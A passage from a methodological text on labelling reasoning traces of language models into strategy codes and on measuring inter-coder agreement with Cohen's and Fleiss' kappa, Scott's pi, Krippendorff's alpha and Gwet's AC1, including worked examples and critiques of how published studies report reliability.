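| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| So x = 17. | Implement | Gives a new result |
| Let me check by substituting. | Plan | Announces a check without starting it |
| 3 times 17 is 51, which matches. | Verify | Calculates, but in order to test 17 |
| Wait, x has to be even. | Verify | Gives a reason why 17 is wrong |
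| Maybe factoring works better. | Explore | Suggests another method without testing anything |
| Factoring gives x = 16. | Implement | Gives a new result |

Two of the six sentences are labelled Verify, the same share as in the earlier example based on Li and colleagues' guidebook. The calculation has that label in both examples, but the other Verify sentence was the announcement there and is the objection here. Two studies could therefore report the same rate of verification for this passage while agreeing on only one of the three sentences that either of them labelled Verify.

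The objection, "x has to be even", is the hardest case. On its own, it states a condition of the problem and would be labelled Read. A coder can recognise it as a test only by remembering that the current answer is odd, so the entry specifies how much context to read. Coders who see sentences in isolation, or a language model that receives them in small batches, could not apply this rule.

### Plans, checks and hesitations

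No codebook entry can list every sentence, and in reasoning traces the hard cases tend to fall on a few boundaries between labels. One is the boundary between planning and reasoning, where Lee and colleagues' coders disagreed about the sentence ending "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X". Li and colleagues define a plan by its commitment to a next step, whereas "we can" states a possibility. They also use a sentence about getting an equation into a certain form, so that the solver can plug in a value, as a model example of Analyze. By analogy, the midpoint sentence would be Analyze too, although many readers would call both sentences plans.

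It is probably better to label the sentence about the midpoint formula by looking at the next segment than by checking whether it says "can" or "will". The verb rule would be easy to apply, but it would make the share of planning depend on a model's choice of verb. If the model goes on to use the formula, the sentence served as a plan. If the sentence is also where the trace first establishes that Z is the midpoint, it contains a deduction as well, and the codebook needs to either split the sentence or specify which label takes precedence.

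Li and colleagues' two levels of labels work well for planning in the middle of a check, but the announcement that opens the check still needs its own rule. Li and colleagues count it as Verify, while Lee and colleagues and the entry above count it as a plan. Announcements should count as Verify in a study of how often a model turns to checking, but not in a study of how much checking it does, because a model can write "Let me double-check" and then simply repeat its answer.

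At the paragraph level, Li and colleagues apply the label Verify to every paragraph that belongs to a check, including routine algebra and the final boxed answer. They also advise that General normally applies only to the initial attempt, so if a model finds an error during a check and then solves the whole problem again, the correct solution will usually be labelled Verify or Explore. A high share of Verify paragraphs may therefore include a good deal of ordinary problem solving.

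Hesitation is difficult to code because the same words can introduce many kinds of sentences. Li and colleagues code "Wait." as Monitor and "Wait, let me make sure." as Verify. They code a sentence as Explore if "Wait" introduces a tentative conclusion with a question mark, and as Analyze if it introduces a small piece of arithmetic. The underlying principle, to ignore the opening word and code what follows, is sound.

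Other codebooks draw the boundaries between labels differently. Suppose a model wonders whether it has made a mistake, says that it will double-check, and calculates a step again. Shahariar and colleagues' rules assign these to three different states: uncertainty, augmentation (their term for auxiliary strategies) and backtracking. Under Li and colleagues' guidebook, all three could be Verify. A study using the first codebook would then record two transitions, while a study using the second would record none.

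### One label or several, many codes or few

Some of these disputes arise only because each segment gets a single label. "3 times 17 is 51, which matches" is both a calculation and a check, and a coder allowed two labels could record both. Huang and colleagues chose a single label so that they could calculate agreement and compare frequencies. With one label per segment, the shares add up to 100% and every transition has a clear start and end. However, the precedence rule always discards the same secondary function, so under the entry above, calculations done during checks never count as calculations.

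Ramineni and colleagues ask instead whether each behaviour is present anywhere in a trace. Each code becomes a yes-or-no question with its own kappa, which makes it easy to see which definitions coders apply consistently. If a trace contains both an unsupported assumption about a group and an acknowledgement of possible bias, coders can record both. But they have to answer every question for every trace, and the answers don't show where or how often a behaviour occurred.

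That missing information can matter. Chen and colleagues first used LOT to record only whether each trait was present, then to label traces sentence by sentence and count the traits. Counting improved their accuracy in distinguishing the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest by 3% to 14%. On harder questions, the models often seemed to use the same behaviours at different rates. A primary label plus an optional secondary one is a reasonable compromise for segments, as long as a study reports agreement on each separately.

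The length of the list involves a similar trade-off, because using fewer, broader codes can raise agreement but loses detail. Shahariar and colleagues' augmentation state covers recalling a fact, testing an example, trying another path, planning and double-checking, so coders can agree on the label for "Let me check" without deciding whether it is a plan or a check. Suppose two coders disagree on 20 of 100 segments, and in 12 of those one chose Plan and the other Verify. Merging the two codes raises their raw agreement from 80% to 92%, but the merged labels can't be used to measure how much the model verifies.

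Merging codes can never lower raw agreement, so a short list will often look more reliable even if its coders are no more careful. Long lists are slower to apply, and their rare codes provide few cases to learn from. Their advantage is that a researcher can merge fine codes after the labelling but cannot split coarse ones. Shahariar and colleagues, for example, define six subtypes of augmentation but treat them as one state for simplicity. Reporting agreement for both the fine and the merged codes would show which distinctions the coders could make.

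### What a guidebook does for a language model

A language model also needs definitions of the codes. Li and colleagues tested this on responses they had coded by hand. They had three models label the responses with no guidance, with some labelled examples, with the guidebook, and with both the examples and the guidebook. The table gives the share of model labels that matched the human labels, first for paragraphs and then for sentences.

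| Guidance | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 / 0.595 | 0.460 / 0.590 | 0.388 / 0.475 |
| Examples | 0.559 / 0.604 | 0.647 / 0.628 | 0.537 / 0.504 |
| Guidebook | 0.740 / 0.676 | 0.723 / 0.655 | 0.656 / 0.577 |
| Both | 0.757 / 0.681 | 0.697 / 0.626 | 0.714 / 0.609 |

The guidebook helped every model, far more with paragraphs than with sentences. GPT-4.1 gained 30 percentage points on paragraphs and 8 on sentences. The difference is probably because the paragraph codes depend on conventions that no one could guess from their names, such as the rule that algebra inside a check is labelled "Verify". Sentence codes such as "Plan" and "Read" are closer to their everyday meanings, so a model could apply them tolerably well without the guidebook.

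Examples alone helped less than the guidebook in every case. Adding them to the guidebook helped GPT-4o but made Gemini slightly worse, so more guidance isn't always better. The experiment tested the guidebook only as a whole, so it's unclear whether the definitions, the typical phrases or the rulings on difficult sentences made the difference. Newer models have replaced the three models tested, and may gain more or less from the guidebook.

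The human coders used the same guidebook, so a higher score shows that the model followed the guidebook's conventions, including any that are arbitrary. With both kinds of guidance, GPT-4.1 matched 68.1% of all sentence labels, but 80.5% on the 30% of the data that Li and colleagues set aside for testing other classifiers (where most of its errors involved Verify). That implies about 63% on the remainder. The paper does not explain this gap, which is much larger than a random division of the sentences would normally produce.

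### Removing codes that don't work

Researchers can remove a code that remains unreliable after every attempt to define it. Ramineni and colleagues dropped two of their eight codes, Missing Logic and Unresolved, because their kappas were only 0.18 and 0.07. These kappas compare a language model's labels (DeepSeek-V3.2) with human labels, so they do not show that people could not agree. On a pilot set, the two human coders' agreement about Unresolved had risen from 0.31 to 1.00 after they refined the instructions.

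The distinction affects what a researcher should do next. If people cannot agree on a code, the definition may be too vague, or the behaviour may not be visible in the text. If people agree but the model does not match them, the code may still be usable, though not by that model. Ramineni and colleagues needed labels for some 250,000 traces, far too many for people to code, so dropping the two codes made sense for their purposes. They could also have kept the codes for a smaller sample labelled by hand.

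Removing the two codes makes the remaining labels more reliable as a group, but the behaviours are still in the traces. Judging by their names, the codes covered gaps in an argument and traces that end without settling the question. Either could plausibly contribute to a stereotyped answer. The main analysis found that overthinking was the strongest predictor of such answers, but only among the behaviours that remained on the list. A published codebook should therefore include the dropped codes, with their definitions and scores, so that readers know what the taxonomy no longer covers.

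The cut-off also deserves less weight than it usually gets. A third code, for outside knowledge about the topic, passed with a kappa of 0.30, though DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the human label on only 64% of traces. There seems to be little reason to trust that code and exclude one at 0.29.

### Testing on traces that did not shape the rules

Relabelling traces that coders have already discussed is a poor test of revised instructions. In the same study's pilot, two coders labelled 12 traces, discussed their differences, refined the instructions and labelled the same 12 again. Kappa for one code, reflection on the intent of the question, rose from 0.00 to 1.00, and six of the seven codes that they could score ended at 1.00. The coders may have agreed because they remembered the discussion, so these scores don't show that the new instructions would help anyone else.

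The eighth code, Missing Logic, did not occur in the pilot, so the coders had refined its definition without any positive cases. They then labelled 100 traces independently, which is a proper test. The paper describes agreement on these traces as strong but gives coefficients only for the pilot.

A rule written to settle one sentence may fail on the next. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by using separate traces to develop the codebook, check agreement and produce the results. The precaution was worthwhile, since agreement fell from a kappa of 0.79 in the check to 0.57 in the main sample. The main sample also included traces from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model whose traces were not used to develop the codebook. But it excluded traces of more than 3,000 tokens, and Qwen3-32B's median trace was longer than that on two of the three benchmarks.

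Language-model coders should also be tested on traces that were not used to develop the codebook or choose the model. Lee and colleagues' coders discussed their disagreements over 31 traces and added the outcomes to the instructions and examples for the models. The team then chose the model that scored best on those 31 traces. Li and colleagues scored their three models on all the hand-coded responses, apparently including those used to develop the guidebook. In both studies, the scores may be somewhat higher than the models would get on traces from elsewhere, though not necessarily by much.

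The new traces should differ from those used to write the rules in the same ways that the study's later data will. Ramineni and colleagues wrote their rules while reading Qwen3 traces. Their codebook counts returning to the same answer options more than three times as a sign of overthinking, and the Qwen3 traces labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens. When they applied the codebook to GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces averaged 86 tokens even at its higher effort setting, they found no overthinking. That model may well deliberate less, but traces that short also have little room to return to the same options four times.

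The test set also has to be large enough to measure agreement on rare codes. In Huang and colleagues' code-generation traces, revision and closure together made up 5.6% of segments. At that rate, the 92 segments in their agreement check would have contained about five revision or closure segments, too few to show whether coders can tell a revision from a new plan.

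## Agreement coefficients and where they mislead

Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 segments and mark every segment in which the model backtracks. Their decisions (the counts are invented) compare like this:

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A does not | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The coders agreed on 96% of the segments. Cohen's kappa for this table is 0.48, and Gwet's AC1 is 0.96. When one coder marked a segment, the other also marked it 50% of the time. All four figures are correct, so a paper that reports only one can make the coding look excellent or poor.

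### Six ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of segments to which both coders gave the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because it depends on how many codes there are and how often coders use them. Two people who label at random, using all codes equally often, will agree on about half of the segments if there are two codes and about an eighth if there are eight. Chance agreement is higher when one code is very common. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a case in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Coders who guessed at those rates would agree 90.5% of the time, so observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

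Most chance-corrected coefficients therefore have the same form:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) ÷ (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The result is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved. The coefficients differ in how they calculate Ae.

Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes both coders guess at the same rates, estimated by pooling their labels. If p is a code's share of all the labels, Ae is the sum of p² over the codes. In the example, Ae is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.9232, and pi is (0.96 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48.

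Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement as if each coder guessed at their own rates. For each code, it multiplies A's share of segments by B's share, and Ae is the sum of these products. Here kappa equals pi because both coders marked 40 segments. If A had instead marked 60 segments and B had marked 20, all among A's 60, agreement would still be 96% and pi would still be 0.479, but kappa would rise slightly to 0.485, even though A would have marked three times as many segments as B.

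Artstein and Poesio defend both pi and kappa, for different purposes. A study usually measures agreement on a small sample to judge labels that other coders, or one coder alone, will produce later. Differences in the coders' habits make those labels less reproducible, so pi is the better choice. Kappa is more useful for judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular coders agreed. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend buying, their agreement is more convincing than that of two optimists. In practice the two values are usually close.

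Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the method to more than two coders. For each segment it calculates the share of pairs of coders who agree:

agreement on a segment = sum of n(n − 1) over the codes ÷ c(c − 1)

Here c is the number of coders and n is the number who chose a given code. If three coders choose Verify, Verify and Plan, one of the three pairs agrees, so the segment scores 0.33. Ao is the average over all segments, and Ae is again the sum of p², calculated from all the coders' labels. Despite its name, the coefficient generalizes Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. According to Artstein and Poesio, this has caused much confusion, so anyone who reports "kappa" should specify which coefficient they used.

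Krippendorff's alpha for labels has the same form as his alpha for unitizing:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the average distance between labels that different coders gave to the same segment. De is the average distance between any two labels in the data, regardless of segment. With ordinary codes, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. The example has 2,000 labels, of which 80 mark backtracking, so De is 2 × 80 × 1,920 ÷ (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.0768. Do is 0.04, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.0768 = 0.48. For ordinary codes, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. Its advantages are that it can count some disagreements less than others and can be calculated when some labels are missing.

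AC1 comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It uses the general formula with a different estimate of chance:

Ae = sum of p(1 − p) over the codes ÷ (K − 1)

K is the number of codes. With two codes, the chance-agreement term equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.0768 in the example. AC1 is then (0.96 − 0.0768) ÷ (1 − 0.0768) = 0.96.

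| Coefficient | Model of chance | Coders | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | Two, or an average over pairs | Drops segments without two labels |
| Scott's pi | Both coders guess at the same pooled rates | Two | Drops segments without two labels |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder guesses at their own rates | Two; others have extended it | Drops segments without two labels |
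| Fleiss' kappa | All coders guess at the same pooled rates | Two or more | Needs the same number of labels on every segment |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All labels go into one pool, and pairs come out at random | Two or more | Uses every segment with at least two labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coders guess on only some of the segments | Two or more | Needs complete labels in the 2008 formula; later versions accept gaps |

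No agreement coefficient can correct for labels that are not missing at random. If coders skip the segments they find unclear, alpha can still be computed, but it will mostly measure agreement on the easy segments.

### Why rare codes score lower

Now suppose half of the segments contain backtracking. Both coders mark the same 480 segments, each marks another 20 alone, and both leave the remaining 480 unmarked. They still agree on 96% of segments, but kappa is 0.92.

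| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by kappa | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The coders disagree on 4% of segments for both codes. That is a small fraction of the 50% disagreement that guessing would produce for the common code, but more than half of the 7.7% it would produce for the rare code.

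Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, treated this prevalence problem as one of two paradoxes of kappa. The other is that kappa can rise when coders use a code at different rates, as with the coders who marked 60 and 20 segments. Many later writers have seen low kappa despite high agreement as a defect of the coefficient.

Artstein and Poesio think that the low values are justified. If nearly all segments belong to one category, coders can agree almost all the time without being able to tell the categories apart. The real test is whether they agree on the rare one. They show that for a rare code kappa is approximately

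d ÷ (d + e)

where d is the share of segments that both coders mark and e is the share that each marks alone. In the example this is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.50, close to the exact value of 0.48. It is also the agreement on positive cases, which is twice the number of segments marked by both coders, divided by the total number of marks: 2 × 20 ÷ (40 + 40). For a rare code, then, kappa is roughly the probability that one coder's mark has the other's support.

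A model in Gwet's paper helps separate the coders' skill from the quality of their labels. Suppose two coders each label 98% of segments correctly, both among those that contain backtracking and among those that don't, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 96% of segments however common backtracking is, but kappa is 0.92 if half of the segments contain it and 0.48 if only 2% do. In the 2% case, the expected counts almost exactly match those in the first table.

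The lower kappa reflects worse backtracking labels, but it doesn't mean that the coders were less careful. Of 1,000 segments, 20 contain backtracking, and each coder finds nearly all of them. Each also marks about 20 of the other 980 by mistake, so about half of their backtracking labels are wrong. A study that used these labels to count backtracking would report about twice the true rate.

Kappa depends partly on how common each label is, so it is risky to compare kappas from different kinds of text. If coders reach a kappa of 0.75 on traces from a model that often backtracks and 0.55 on traces from one that rarely does, they may be equally skilled at labelling both. The labels for the second model are still less trustworthy, which matters when comparing the two models.

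### The dispute over AC1

Gwet begins his case for AC1 with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. The raters agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which suggests slightly less agreement than expected by chance. He argues that pi and kappa go wrong by treating every label as a possible guess. In his model, a rater is certain about most cases and classifies those correctly, and guesses only on the rest, so only agreements that involve a guess should count as chance agreement.

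AC1 uses how evenly the labels are distributed to estimate how much the raters guessed. An even split suggests that they may have guessed throughout, while a very uneven one suggests that they hardly guessed. Gwet tested this in simulations where 95% of cases had the trait and each rater guessed on 5% of cases. On average, kappa fell 32% to 39% below the reliability built into the simulation, whereas AC1 was within 1% of it.

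However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the coefficient. Every label that wasn't a guess was correct, and every guess was an even choice between the two categories. Coders of reasoning traces often disagree for reasons other than guessing. For example, one may consistently label "Wait, x has to be even" as backtracking while the other labels it as a check.

In Gwet's full table of 125 people, one rater placed two people in the rare category, the other placed five there, and they never chose the same person. The raters may have been right about nearly everyone else, but a coefficient near zero fairly describes how well they agreed on the rare cases.

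AC1 remains high even when a coder never uses a code. If A marks 40 of 1,000 segments as backtracking and B marks none, kappa is exactly 0 but AC1 is 0.96, very slightly higher than when the coders agreed on 20 segments. This happens because, with two codes, AC1's chance term is the rate at which coders guessing at the pooled rates would disagree. In the original example, kappa's chance term is 0.9232 and AC1's is 0.0768, which add up to 1. As a code becomes rarer, kappa therefore subtracts more for chance and AC1 subtracts less.

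Hoek and Scholman (2017) show the same effect in *Evaluating discourse annotation* with three invented tables of 120 items. The coders agree on 83% of the items in each table.

| Items that both coders put in the first category | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0 | −0.09 | 0.80 |

AC1 is highest where the coders never agree on the first category. It also rises if the codebook contains codes that nobody uses. Adding an empty third category to the first table raises AC1 from 0.67 to 0.78 and leaves kappa unchanged. A researcher studying reasoning traces could therefore raise AC1 by listing behaviours that never occur.

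Hoek and Scholman nevertheless consider AC1 promising for discourse labels, which are usually uneven, and encourage researchers to consider both coefficients. They point out that a kappa around zero implies the coders guessed throughout, although they were probably sure about many of the items in the common category. They also give an example in which one coder puts 5 of 120 items in the first category, the other puts 115 there, and they agree on only 10 items. Kappa is about 0, while AC1 is −0.83, which better reflects the near-total disagreement. But Scott's pi is also −0.83, because the improvement comes from pooling the coders' rates, which doesn't require AC1.

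AC1 is a poor choice as the only coefficient for reasoning traces. The codes that interest researchers most, such as backtracking, are often rare, and AC1 can be high even when coders cannot identify them. Reporting AC1 does little harm if kappa or alpha is reported too, along with the agreement on positive cases. It is more useful still to report the four counts from the table of two coders' yes/no decisions, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them.

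### One coefficient for eight codes

Most strategy taxonomies have several codes, and papers often report a single kappa for all of them. Suppose the two coders use eight codes, backtracking has the same counts as before, and the other seven codes share the remaining segments about equally. The coders also disagree on 70 of the 940 segments that neither calls backtracking. They agree on 890 of 1,000 segments in total, and the pooled kappa is 0.87. Most readers would conclude from this that the whole taxonomy is reliable, although the kappa for backtracking alone is 0.48.

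The pooled kappa would hardly change if agreement on backtracking were much worse. If the coders never agreed on a backtracking segment but still used every code equally often, they would agree on 850 segments and the pooled kappa would be 0.83. AC1 would also be 0.83, so switching to it would not reveal the problem.

A pooled coefficient is a weighted average of the values for the individual codes. For Scott's pi, each code's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its share of all labels. With these numbers, backtracking has 4.4% of the total weight. If a paper's main finding concerns backtracking, over 95% of the weight in its reliability figure comes from other codes.

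Agreement on each code is easy to calculate by treating the code as a yes-or-no question, as Ramineni and colleagues did for whole traces. A useful report gives, for each code, the number of segments each coder marked, the number both marked, and kappa or alpha. Artstein and Poesio also recommend publishing the confusion matrix, which tabulates one coder's labels against the other's. If B gave the label Verify to 18 of the 20 segments that only A called backtracking, the codebook probably needs a clearer rule for distinguishing those two codes. If B's labels for those segments were scattered over all the other codes, the definition of backtracking may be the problem.

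Researchers may also be tempted to merge codes that a confusion matrix shows coders mixing up. In one study that Artstein and Poesio describe, coders labelled the meanings of French nouns, and merging similar meanings raised the coefficient from about 0.45 to 0.86. Artstein and Poesio warn that this is not equivalent to running the study with fewer categories. The researcher chose the mergers by looking at the disagreements, so some of the gain may not recur with new coders or new texts.

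Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's recommendation that a sample be large enough for every category to yield at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each use a code on 4% of segments will agree on it by chance in 0.16% of them, so the recommendation, taken literally, requires 3,125 double-coded segments. A researcher could reduce that number by adding traces that are likely to contain the code, but coefficients from such a sample would not apply directly to ordinary traces, where the code is rarer.

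### Several labels on one segment

The usual coefficients assume that each segment gets exactly one label, so a study whose codebook allows several needs another way to count agreement.

The simplest solution is again to ask a yes-or-no question about each code and report a separate coefficient for each one. Researchers who label dialogue have done this for decades, because one utterance can answer a question and also show that the speaker understood it. In a 1997 study by Core and Allen, which Artstein and Poesio cite, the coefficient was 0.76 for answers, 0.42 for expressions of agreement and 0.15 for commitments to a future action. Low values like these led many researchers to return to one label per utterance.

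Percent agreement is especially misleading when a study pools the yes-or-no decisions about whether each code applies to each segment. Suppose two coders each assign one of eight codes to every segment and never choose the same one. They still agree on the six codes that neither chose, so the study could report 75% agreement.

The alternative is to treat all the labels on a segment as a set and use alpha with one of several distances for partial matches. Jaccard's distance is 1 minus the ratio of shared codes to distinct codes across both sets. Dice's is 1 minus the ratio of twice the number of shared codes to the total number of labels from both coders. Passonneau's is 1/3 if one set contains the other and 2/3 if they overlap in any other way. All three are 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no codes in common.

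| Coder A | Coder B | Exact match only | Jaccard | Dice | Passonneau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement, Verify | Verify | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Implement, Verify | Verify, Monitor | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Partial credit is reasonable, since a coder who chose only Verify did see part of what the other saw. But alpha depends on the choice of distance, and there is often no clear reason to prefer one. In one experiment by Artstein and Poesio, 18 coders marked which expressions in a dialogue referred to the same thing. Alpha was 0.64 with Jaccard's distance, 0.65 with Passonneau's and 0.69 with Dice's, while a coefficient that counted only identical sets as agreement was 0.48. In another experiment, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.998 depending on how they measured disagreement about where a passage began and ended.

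Separate coefficients for each code are the better main result for reasoning traces because they do not depend on a distance between sets of codes. A set-based alpha can be a useful summary of them if the paper names the distance and also reports the value for exact matches.

### How certain a coefficient is

A coefficient calculated from a sample of segments varies from sample to sample. Researchers usually report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the original backtracking example, Gwet's variance formula for pi gives a standard error of 0.07 and an interval from 0.34 to 0.62. The interval is wide for 1,000 segments because only 60 of them contain a mark from either coder.

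Papers sometimes report that kappa is significantly greater than zero. This is weak evidence of reliability, because trained coders should do far better than chance, and Cohen called such a result trivial. Fleiss's original variance formula assumes that coders agree only by chance. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa* warns that the formula cannot produce valid confidence intervals, although SPSS and at least one R package have used it to compute standard errors.

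A larger difficulty is that the standard formulas treat every segment as an independent random draw, even though segments from the same trace are related. A model may use the same ambiguous phrase throughout a long solution, so two coders who read it differently will disagree every time. Early in the trace, the coders may also form different views of what the model is attempting, which then affect how they label much of the rest. A hundred segments from one trace therefore contain less information about agreement than a hundred segments from a hundred traces.

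Resampling whole traces, a form of bootstrapping, takes this into account:

1. Draw traces at random from the double-coded sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some traces will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the segments of each drawn trace, with both coders' labels, and calculate the coefficient.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

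The effect can be large. If disagreements among the same 1,000 segments are as concentrated as possible, with kappa still at 0.48, the coders mark exactly the same segments as backtracking in half of the traces and never mark the same one in the other half. Each coder marks 4% of the segments in every trace. The intervals are then as follows.

| Source of the 1,000 segments | What is resampled | 95% interval for kappa |
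|---|---|---|
| Any | Segments, as if independent | 0.34 to 0.62 |
| 40 traces of 25 segments | Traces | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| 10 traces of 100 segments | Traces | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| 4 traces of 250 segments | Traces | −0.04 to 1.00 |

With 40 short traces, resampling traces makes little difference to the interval. With ten long ones, the interval is more than twice as wide as the usual formula suggests, and with four it covers almost the whole range from chance to perfect agreement. Real disagreements are probably less concentrated than this, so real intervals would usually be narrower. But long reasoning traces can contain hundreds of segments, so a study may have thousands of labels from only a few dozen traces. For a fixed amount of coding time, labelling parts of many traces is better than labelling all of a few, provided coders can still read enough context.

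The bootstrap is unreliable with very few traces because it can only draw from the traces already collected. The four-trace result suggests that the sample is too small to estimate agreement. If several traces are attempts at the same problem, they may share its difficulties, so the researcher should resample problems instead of traces.

Rare codes make kappa even less stable in small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 95% of cases in one category, kappa had a standard deviation of 0.39 across samples of 20 cases and 0.16 across samples of 100. For the samples of 20, the usual variance formula for kappa understated the true variance by a factor of nearly five.

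None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of coders. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the coders are also a sample from all the people who might have done the work. Two coders are too few to estimate well how much the results would have differed with another pair. A third or fourth coder improves the estimate and makes it less likely that everyone shares the same unusual reading of the codebook.

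### Where the thresholds come from

Papers usually interpret a coefficient with one of two scales. The more generous one comes from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch and is especially common in medicine. It describes values of zero and below as poor agreement, up to 0.20 as slight, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial and above that as almost perfect. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Others have kept the divisions and changed the labels. Altman calls the top two bands "good" and "very good", which *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers because "almost perfect" seems too flattering.

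The stricter scale comes from Krippendorff's work on content analysis. In its usual form, values of at least 0.800 are good and values between 0.667 and 0.800 allow only tentative conclusions. Computational linguists adopted the scale after Jean Carletta's influential 1996 article. Artstein and Poesio trace the 0.667 figure to Krippendorff's 1980 book, where he offered it in a "highly tentative and cautious" way. By 2004 he regarded 0.800 as the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that "a pretty low standard".

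Hoek and Scholman point out that neither scale has a theoretical basis. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, so they suggest 0.8 if a threshold is necessary. But they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, and note that discourse researchers have built useful collections of labelled text with agreement of around 0.7.

The scales for interpreting one coefficient also don't necessarily apply to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. In the backtracking example, doing so would change the label from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Giving partial credit for overlapping sets of labels creates a similar problem, because a lenient distance function can raise alpha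 above a threshold it would otherwise miss.

A fixed threshold is also harder to reach for rare codes. The coders who were right about 98% of segments would pass 0.800 if half of the segments contained backtracking, but would fall below 0.667 if only 2% did. A team that drops every code below the threshold will therefore tend to lose its rare codes first, including some that its coders apply as carefully as the others. Labels that are right half the time may still be good enough for finding examples for people to examine.

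Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend that researchers choose an agreement target before they start, based on how they plan to use the labels, such as to compare groups. They discuss agreement between a language model and human reference labels, but the advice applies equally to two human coders. For a code like backtracking, the target should apply to that code's own coefficient. Whether the coding has met the target depends on the whole interval. In the original example, kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.62, or from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

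## How well human coders agree

Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 in the check but only 0.57 in the main sample, with essentially the same codebook. The first is just below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800, but all the paper's findings about behaviour come from the main sample.

### One codebook, two results

The coders were authors of the paper and worked alone both times. The check used four code-generation traces and four bug-fixing traces. The main sample had 13 traces of each kind from each of four models.

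| | Check | Main sample |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 8 | 104 |
| Segments | 92 | 3,943 |
| Segments per trace | 12 | 38 |
| Coders | Three | Two of the same three |
| Raw agreement | All three agreed on 76% | The two agreed on 68.6% |
| Coefficient | Fleiss' kappa, 0.790 | Cohen's kappa, 0.57 |

The change of coefficient can't explain the drop. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two coders, and for any two coders Cohen's kappa is at least as high as pi, so switching from Fleiss' kappa to Cohen's could only have raised the second value. Raw agreement fell too. All three coders agreed on 70 of the 92 segments in the check, so the two who later labelled the main sample must have agreed on at least 76%. The published figures imply that an average pair agreed on 83% or 84%.

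Eight traces are few enough for chance to affect the measured agreement. If the true rate of agreement had been 68.6% all along, two coders would agree on between 59% and 78% of 92 random segments in 95 of 100 such samples. The range is wider when the segments come from only eight traces. At that true rate, an average of 83% would be unlikely but possible.

R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the one model not used to develop the codebook, can't alone account for the drop in agreement. If the coders agreed on 83% of the segments from the other three models, and each model contributed about the same number, they would have to have agreed on only about 25% of the segments from R1-Distill-Llama-70B to produce the drop, which is no better than chance.

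Trace length is a more likely cause. A short trace can go straight from reading the task to a plan, a test and an answer, whereas a longer one tends to go back and forth. The 52 bug-fixing traces in the main sample contain 193 moves from diagnosis to strategy formation and 130 moves back, about six moves per trace in total. At each move, a coder has to decide where locating the fault ends and planning the repair begins. A sentence like "The loop should start at 1" (an invented example) arguably does both. The main sample includes short, medium and long traces, so the team could test this explanation by calculating agreement for each group.

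The amount of work may also have lowered agreement. The two coders labelled 43 times as many segments as in the check, so their labelling habits had more time to diverge.

Huang and colleagues note that boundary cases remain common when coders apply the codebook beyond the traces used to develop it. This doesn't explain why the two samples differ, because the traces in the check were also new. The coders had refined the boundary rules after the check, which should have made the main sample easier to code. The lower value is the better guide to the paper's results, because it measures agreement on the labels used for those results, before adjudication.

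Even 0.57 somewhat overstates agreement within each task, because it pools two tasks in which the codes occur at very different rates. The final labels contain no diagnosis in code generation, while diagnosis is the most common label in bug fixing. Pooled kappa counts this contrast as agreement beyond chance, although coders can reproduce it just by knowing which task they are looking at. If coders agreed on 68.6% of segments within each task, and used the codes about as often as they appear in the final labels, kappa would be about 0.53 for code generation and 0.51 for bug fixing. Those are the relevant values for a comparison within one task, such as between two models that both fix bugs.

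### Higher agreement in ReasoningFlow

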